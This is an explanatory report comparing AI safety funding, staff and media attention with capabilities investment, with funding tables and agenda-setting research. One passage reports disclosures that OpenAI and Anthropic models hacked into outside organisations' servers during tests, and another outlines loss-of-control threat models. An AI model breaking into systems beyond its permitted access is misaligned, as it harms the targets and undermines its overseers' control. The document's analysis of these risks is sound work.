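# Attention to AI safety, investment in AI capabilities, and how AI developers' warnings are received

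## What the dispute over attention and money is about

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their leaders and researchers say publicly that the technology could escape human control and even cause human extinction, but they continue to build it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with such a warning, and two senior researchers still at the company backed him. The news site Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, described an industry going "full speed ahead" while all but begging for regulation or a global pause.

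Observers draw different conclusions from this. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, treats it as a real dilemma for the executives. She notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down, but the limits he proposes depend on the whole industry acting together. The magazine Current Affairs takes the position stated in its headline, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

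Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds the kind of systems it fears. It argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need access to them to prove it. Anthropic conceded that this forces a trade-off, because research meant to make AI safe might also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. The argument supports having a careful company among the leading developers, but it is a much weaker reason for those developers to move as fast as they do. Amodei himself now argues that they should move more slowly.

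### What the companies build, and what safety work is

Engineers build a modern AI system as a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and adjust the strength of the connections until the network performs well on examples. They do not write out the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of development. Staff first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it teaches the model a broad range of general patterns. In post-training, staff refine the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. They then attach it to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, before releasing the product, which they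 keep updating. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies are investing hundreds of billions in the infrastructure behind such systems.

A model's behaviour comes out of training, so its developers cannot fully predict it. They have to test the finished model to find out what it can do and what it tends to do, which is where much of the distinction between capabilities and safety starts.

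AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities investment is money spent to extend them, including on chips and data centres. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by escaping human control. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds versions of this idea throughout the field, some broader than others. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes AI safety only as machine-learning research on unintended behaviour, which would leave out deliberate misuse.

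Safety work is harder to separate from capabilities work inside a laboratory. Anthropic sorted its research into work that makes models better at any task, work on training methods that make them more helpful, honest and harmless, and work that checks whether those methods succeeded. The second category is hard to classify because it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they like. The method makes chatbots better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers argue over whether it "really" was safety research, but said it was, because later safety methods built on it.

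*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes the stricter test of whether a piece of work improves safety relative to capabilities. Research on anomaly detection, which helps a system recognise unusual inputs, can pass because it can advance without making models much more capable in general. Human feedback is a doubtful case. *Safetywashing* (2024) names the practice of presenting capabilities progress as safety progress, an abuse that a loose boundary between the two makes easier. Companies have a public-relations motive to do this, and researchers who need grants have a motive too.

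Estimates of safety spending, meaning money for work whose main purpose is AI safety, depend on what counts as safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both assessing loss-of-control risk and verifying that a system works as specified. Any competent engineering firm does the latter anyway. A total that includes both will be far larger than one for loss of control alone.

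### Loss of control and existential risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or permission to make payments. A system could have this tendency without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

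People can also lose control passively, by handing important decisions to AI systems even though no system resists human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this to competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions.

Other definitions are broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose definition covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss is easy to reverse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a scale that runs from mild, easily ended "deviation", through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but still easy to end, to "strict" loss of control, which is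 severe and persistent.

ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. If the developers could still shut the models down, these episodes are at the lower end of the scale. They are still relevant to the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, because that judgement relies on evidence published before December 2025.

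Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It overlaps with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A system that nobody could switch off might do great damage from which humanity could still recover, while a person could threaten human survival by using an obedient AI system to design and spread a lethal disease.

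Experts disagree about the extreme outcomes. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Evidence about today's systems can narrow the disagreement but probably cannot end it.

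### Who counts as an AI developer

"AI developer" covers a company that builds leading AI models and the people who lead or do that work there. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are clear examples. They see models before the public does, and they have a great deal to gain or lose from how investors, customers and lawmakers react to what they say.

Coxon is a harder case. He spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI, and gave his warning as he left. A public warning from a former developer still counts as a developer warning, but its parts deserve different weight. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the extinction forecast absurd, yet defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that he can testify to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. Marcus considers other things Coxon says speculative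 or outside his expertise. Coxon's job at Anthropic lets him testify that "my colleagues are afraid", but it does not make "we may all be dead by 2030" more than a forecast. Umoh adds that the longer someone takes part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt at absolution.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio run no leading AI company, but their public statements count as developer warnings because they did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind today's systems. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. Hinton would also count as a former developer because he worked at Google until 2023. Bengio is an academic who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and founded a nonprofit for AI safety research. People have much less reason to suspect that their warnings are advertisements than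 they would with a chief executive's, because neither man has a leading model to sell. However, their standing does not settle whether they are right, since Yann LeCun shared the award with them and has long dismissed fears of extinction.

### Attention in the media, among the public and in government

"Attention", like "safety", can mean several things. Media attention is the number and prominence of news stories. Public attention is what people think about and fear, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Policy attention consists of hearings, laws and budgets. Any of these can rise while the others stay flat.

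Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw ran the founding test of this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and reported it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political news from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. They sorted the answers and the stories into the same 15 categories and compared the emphasis each issue received. The correlation between media emphasis and voters' concerns was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

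Those numbers compare voters as a group with the media as a group, over a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw said that a correlation did not prove the effect. Voters and editors might both have been responding to events, or editors might have been serving interests that readers already had. McCombs and Shaw answered the first explanation by arguing that most voters had no way to follow a national campaign except through the media, and the second by citing studies showing that journalists and audiences differ sharply over what makes news. They also checked whether voters were attending only to news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' concerns matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred candidate or party.

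Three decades later, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, called the evidence mixed but mostly supportive, especially for issues that most people do not experience directly. In Texas, for example, the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Public concern correlated with newspaper coverage of crime (0.70), and slightly more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people (0.78).

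This pattern applies to some AI risks more than others. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that coverage matters most for new technologies that ordinary citizens have little experience of. Almost a billion people were already using AI systems by early 2026, and parents can see for themselves how chatbots affect homework, but nobody has first-hand experience of AI causing human extinction. If agenda-setting works as the research suggests, news coverage should have more influence over how much people think about extinction than over how much they think about AI's effects on schools.

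People can also think about a danger without believing the person who warns of it. McCombs and Shaw cite the political scientist Bernard Cohen's observation that the press is far better at telling readers what to think about than at telling them what to think.

### Framing

Coverage also varies in what it stresses. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what to do. He illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same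 programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22% chose it.

News about AI developers' warnings can easily be framed in different ways. Suppose the head of an AI company asks governments to agree on limits. One editor writes "AI chief warns technology could outrun human control", and another writes "AI chief talks of doomsday as anger over data centres grows". Both headlines could be accurate. The first presents the technology as the problem, the executive as a witness and regulation as the remedy. The second presents the executive as part of the problem and draws the reader's attention to the data centres.

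Real headlines from September 2026 divide in a similar way. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported for Fox Business that Altman and Amodei were urging world leaders to cooperate, under the headline *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Nine days earlier, The Intercept had published *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). A researcher counting articles that mention existential risk would count both, although Lennard's purpose was to shift readers' attention from that risk to AI's existing harms.

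### Two opposed complaints

One side in the dispute holds that AI safety gets too little money and attention. In September 2026, two former Anthropic safety researchers said that existential threats were receiving too little attention, ABC News reported. People who share their view point to the gap between what companies spend on capabilities and what anyone spends on safety.

The other side, whose view is known as the distraction hypothesis, holds that existential risk gets too much attention compared with harms that AI already causes. Its supporters differ considerably. Lennard leaves open what the executives believe but argues that talk of extinction suits them either way, coming just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but says the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Ethan Mollick,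 a professor at the Wharton business school, is milder still. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that the worry was crowding out decisions about jobs, schools and health care.

Both complaints could be right, because extinction might get heavy press coverage while research to prevent it is underfunded. The dispute is also partly about definitions. The broad definition of AI safety covers several present harms, such as deliberate misuse, but not data centres' water use.

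The distraction hypothesis depends on attention being scarce, so that more concern about extinction means less concern about something else. This is plausible for the news, because Weaver and colleagues note that the news agenda has limited capacity. It is much less obvious for the public. Someone frightened by a warning about extinction might start to worry about jobs as well, which would help the cause the warning supposedly harmed. For the public, the hypothesis holds only if concern about present harms drops, or grows less than it would have without the warnings.

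The complaint that safety is neglected has a different weakness. It depends on a standard for how much is enough, and the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending doesn't provide one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Almost any existing safety budget looks small on that estimate, but someone who thinks the chance is negligible could call the same budget generous.

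One argument for expecting AI safety to be neglected does not depend on the odds of extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competition can force companies to trade off risk reduction against faster releases, and that many of the harms fall on people outside the company. Such companies have good commercial reasons to pay for safety work that also improves the product, as human feedback did, and weaker reasons to pay for the rest.

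## How much money goes to AI capabilities and how much to safety

The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025, based on adding up the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the charitable funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies that year, about 500 times as much, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Other defensible choices of what to count put capabilities funding at anywhere from about 10 to about 1,000 times safety funding.

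### What counts as safety spending

Money counts as safety spending if the main purpose of the work is safety. That purpose is fairly easy to establish for a grant, because the funder usually states what the money is for. It is harder to establish for a company's research budget, because the same engineers may be trying to make a model both safer and more useful.

Training on human feedback is hard to classify as safety or capabilities spending, and the choice can move a great deal of money from one total to the other. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $19.5 billion a year at that pace. Each tenth of that budget counted as safety adds more than $1.9 billion a year to the safety total, slightly more than all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. One way to decide is to ask whether the company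 would pay for the work even if nobody there cared about safety. It would pay for much of this training, because anyone who sells a chatbot has to stop it insulting customers. Training a model to refuse help with a biological weapon is easier to count as safety, because it probably wins few sales.

Including computer security could also greatly increase the total. Keeping thieves from copying a dangerous model is AI safety by almost any definition, and so is keeping a model from breaking out of its test environment. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, includes security in the AI figures it published in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But Stanford HAI also counts $8.4 billion of private investment in 2025 in AI companies that work on cybersecurity and data protection, about 15 times what the philanthropic funders gave. Counting all of that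 as safety funding would make venture capitalists the main funders of AI safety, even though most of it presumably pays for products that protect customers' networks from ordinary criminals.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer or help design a weapon, are easier to classify, except when they overlap with measuring AI progress in general. Coefficient Giving describes a $68 million grant over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmarks and data on where AI is heading and is adding work on the economics of AI. A benchmark can give early warning of a danger, but developers can also use it as a target for improving their models. Leaving Epoch out would remove about $23 million a year, or a little over 1% of the 2026 philanthropic total.

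Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, raises the same worry, because understanding a model better may help engineers make it more capable. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for interpretability under its AI safety programme, while its wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities. Manifund expects the foundation to give $20 million to AI safety in 2026, so even excluding all of that money would barely change the total for philanthropic safety funding. Excluding interpretability could make a much larger difference to the safety spending counted for a company with a large interpretability team.

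Estimates of how much universities contribute to AI safety depend heavily on whose research is counted. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, puts the academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good, and the high one adds safety research by others. The survey's cautious best guess was about $1 million in a normal year. It also aimed to count only research on risks from advanced AI, including existential risk. It left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, which someone mainly worried about the harms AI already causes would consider most of the subject.

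### What investors and companies spend on capabilities

The $285.9 billion covers financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The worldwide figure was $344.7 billion, more than double the 2024 figure. Stanford HAI found 28 deals above $1 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round. These figures probably understate Chinese spending because they leave out state-backed investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

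Private investment is an imperfect measure of effort on AI capabilities. It includes companies that apply AI to medicine or marketing without advancing the leading models, and it leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spend from their own revenue. A company may also hold on to the money it raises. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand.

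Much of the money that private investment figures leave out is capital spending, which companies put into long-lasting assets such as chips and data centres. In February 2026, Angelo (2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at more than $630 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked how those plans grew afterwards.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of October | As of January |
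|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $200 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | over $640 billion |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In October Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion from the July figure because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow for the quarter, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

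Adding this capital spending to the private investment would count some dollars twice. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to press reports summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Money invested in OpenAI can therefore go to Microsoft, which can spend it on data centres. Long-term commitments do not belong in an annual total either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than the four companies' capital spending in 2026.

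### Who pays for safety

Philanthropy is the best documented source. Manifund gives these figures, many of them estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
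| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
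| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The field's budget therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one couple, who decided to spend much faster in 2026. Coefficient Giving attributes the urgency partly to a belief that AI could transform society within a few years, and partly to wanting organisations to be ready for an expected wave of new donors. It approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation that will study alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

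Several of the other expected sums are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Its programme also covers AI's effects on young people and defences against biological threats. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare.

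Governments also fund safety work, but it is hard to work out their annual spending from their announcements. In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so not all of it is government money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* describes a similar arrangement at the US National Science Foundation, whose programme was worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

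The companies' own safety work is probably the largest missing item. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated its cost by guessing the size of each safety team, multiplying by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, the method gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That was probably too low even then, because the large developers use far more computing power than a nonprofit. It is certainly out of date now that one company in the industry spends more than $1.5 billion a month on research and development.

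Securities filings have begun to reveal AI developers' finances, but a filing that reports research and development as a single sum does not show how much went to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty does not require the company to spend any particular share of its money on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make it sound as much like a normal company as possible to investors.

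Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations in the third quarter of 2026. These charges are not safety spending, because the matching is a non-cash cost and donors can support all kinds of causes. But if 30% of the matching eventually reached AI safety groups, that would be more than all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI. Commercial success in AI capabilities could therefore become one of the main sources of money for safety.

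### Working out the ratio

The ratio of safety money to capabilities money was about 1 to 500 in 2025 ($566 million to $285.9 billion). For 2026, the ratio is about 1 to 350, based on the expected $1.85 billion for safety and the more than $640 billion of capital spending that the four companies planned in January. With the higher plans from October, it is just under 1 to 400.

The ratios of 1 to 500 and 1 to 400 don't show that the balance improved within a year, because private investment in American companies and capital spending by four giant companies are different measures. Capital spending for 2025 would make a better comparison, but the available figures conflict. Stanford HAI puts Google's spending that year at more than $150 billion. Angelo reports that Google's parent company planned to double its spending to nearly $185 billion in 2026, which implies about $92 billion for 2025.

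The safety total counts some money twice because it appears under two funders. For example, Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes small grants of its own. Manifund says that this should not change the overall picture much, and a rough check supports that. The total falls by about $55 million, or 3%, if one removes everything that BlueDot and Manifund expect to give in 2026, Moskovitz's $29 million share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, his roughly $5 million for Lightcone Commons, and the $2 million that one closing fund passed to it. Adding recipients' announcements to funders' figures would be a much worse error. For example, the research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but three of its five named supporters are already on Manifund's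 list.

Grants for risks other than AI make a larger difference. Manifund counted $409 million from Coefficient Giving, of which $324 million came from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for AI safety, security and building up the field, and counts biosecurity separately. Using that number lowers the 2025 total to about $508 million and the ratio to 1:560.

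For 2026, the bigger uncertainty is how much of the expected money will arrive. A cautious estimate would use $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, keep Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, count only the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August, and use the $25 million listed in Manifund's grants database for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Making these changes and accounting for the overlaps lowers the total to about $1.4 billion. Capital spending is roughly 500 times that amount.

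Counting safety money from governments and companies would instead raise safety's share. An assumed $300 million a year from governments would move the uncorrected 2026 ratio only from just under 1 to 400 to about 1 to 340. To reach 1 to 100, total safety spending would have to be about $7.3 billion, some $5.5 billion more than Manifund lists. Government institutes are unlikely to spend that much, but companies might, under a generous definition of which training counts as safety work.

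### Growth since 2017 and the claim of 10,000 to 1

The common claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI capabilities as on AI safety appears to overstate the gap. At that ratio, $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 would imply only $74 million for safety, but Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. American private investment in 2025 would imply about $29 million for safety, less than half of what Longview directed to AI that year.

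The ratio was much more reasonable a few years ago. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects earlier estimates of safety spending, starting with about $9 million for 2017. These can be compared with Stanford HAI's figures for worldwide corporate investment in AI, which include mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings as well as private investment.

| Year | Estimated safety spending | Worldwide corporate investment in AI | Ratio |
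|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | $53.7 billion | about 1 to 6,000 |
| 2019 | $40 million | $103.3 billion | about 1 to 2,600 |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | $221.9 billion | 1 to 4,400 up to 1 to 22,000 |
| 2025 | $566 million | $581.7 billion | about 1 to 1,000 |

The investment series overstates spending on capabilities because it includes mergers, which can move billions between shareholders without paying for any chips. The safety estimates are also not fully comparable. The 2019 figure covers only money from effective altruism, while the range for 2020 is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of spending on reducing AI risk. Still, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 falls within the range for 2020, before the field received most of its money, but is about ten times too high for 2025 on the same measure.

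Safety funding grew from $9 million in 2017 to $566 million in 2025, an average of almost 70% a year, but most of that growth is very recent. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $46 million in 2023 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at about $30 million. After changing its name, Open Philanthropy reported commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026, though it may define AI safety more broadly than the earlier survey did.

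That sixfold rise in two years is faster than the growth in capital spending. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Their 2026 plans are roughly three times that. The gap in dollars has still widened by hundreds of billions, because tripling $250 billion adds far more than multiplying $168 million by six. These numbers are encouraging if safety work needs a fixed amount of money, but less so if it has to keep up with the scale of what companies build.

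### Are chips and buildings a fair comparison?

A fair objection to these ratios is that they compare research grants with construction. Some of the capital spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and the rest includes assets for its other businesses. Even a chip in an AI data centre may only be used to answer customers' questions, and never to train a new model.

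Chips and buildings also last for years, while a grant that pays a researcher's salary is used up by the end of the year. Google says that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If all of the $51.4 billion it spent in the quarter were split this way, the cost would be about $6 billion to $8 billion a year for the first several years. Spreading the cost over several years has limits as a correction, because Google buys another large batch of equipment every quarter and some safety grants also cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people, is to receive more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving.

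Computing power is one of the main ingredients of a more capable model, so a company that buys chips is investing in capabilities even if it doesn't classify the purchase as research. Sales to customers also help pay for the next model. Capital spending is therefore a reasonable measure of how much society is investing in AI, but a poor guide to how researchers divide their effort between capabilities and safety.

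Anthropic spends about $19.5 billion a year on research and development, roughly 10 times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. This understates the gap because it compares one company with a whole field of charities. If five developers each spent as much as Anthropic, philanthropic safety spending would be about one-fiftieth of their combined research budgets. If 5% of those budgets already went to safety, counting that share as safety spending would make the ratio of safety to capabilities spending about 1 to 14.

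The five developers and the 5% are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the most useful new information would be a credible account of how the largest developers divide their research budgets. That could change the ratio severalfold, whereas another $50 million from a foundation would hardly affect it. The account would need to make clear how training on human feedback was classified, or a company could improve its apparent record by counting product work as safety research.

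More money would not produce proportionally more safety research. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

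## How many researchers, papers and computers work on safety

A budget shows what a funder has promised to pay, but a headcount better shows whether there are people to do the work. Counting publications also captures work by academics whom no safety funder supports. Computing time matters most inside companies, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot be used to train the next model or serve customers at the same time.

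### Staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the share at 3.4% but criticizes the count for leaving "safety" undefined. Alignment researchers, policy staff and people who deal with abusive users do different jobs. Safety teams also differ greatly in size between companies, with reports putting xAI's at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200.

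Those 11,000 employees include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. Epoch AI found that, over about a year, sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. As a company hires more salespeople, safety's share of its staff falls even if its research department doesn't change. Safety staff as a share of researchers would be a fairer measure.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the whole field, counts 105 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than a third of Olson's figure. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten people working on governance at each of the last two. The two counts were made about six months apart, but hiring is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The lower count includes only teams that work on safety full-time, and its author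 acknowledged that it might be too low for companies growing this fast.

The analysis estimated that AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff at 67 active organisations, and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

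The analysis estimates that technical staff grew 21% a year, based on a curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. The curve uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. The rise from 300 to 600 in three years implies growth of 26% a year, although part of that increase comes from a wider search for organisations.

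One reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might also need to rise by 50% to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200 technical staff. The biggest omission is probably academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The analysis also overcounts in places. It counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of highly advanced AI.

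Another reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of all AI researchers even as their number grows.

A more thorough survey may settle some of this. The training organisation MATS paid for a survey of headcount and spending at every AI safety organisation in spring 2026, and planned to publish a report later in the year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who collected the data, describes the difficulties of counting. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up staff pages would count him four times. The contractor was not on any organisation's staff page. Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, devotes only an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk.

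Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the hardest company to classify. It has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees, but its public output appears to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Including those employees would add 8% to the 2025 count of technical safety staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether they belong in it. The contractor was more certain that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams".

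### Papers

Counts of research papers suggest that safety's share of the field is growing. One count, completed in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities.

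| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The figure for 2023 fits an earlier estimate in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) that 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety.

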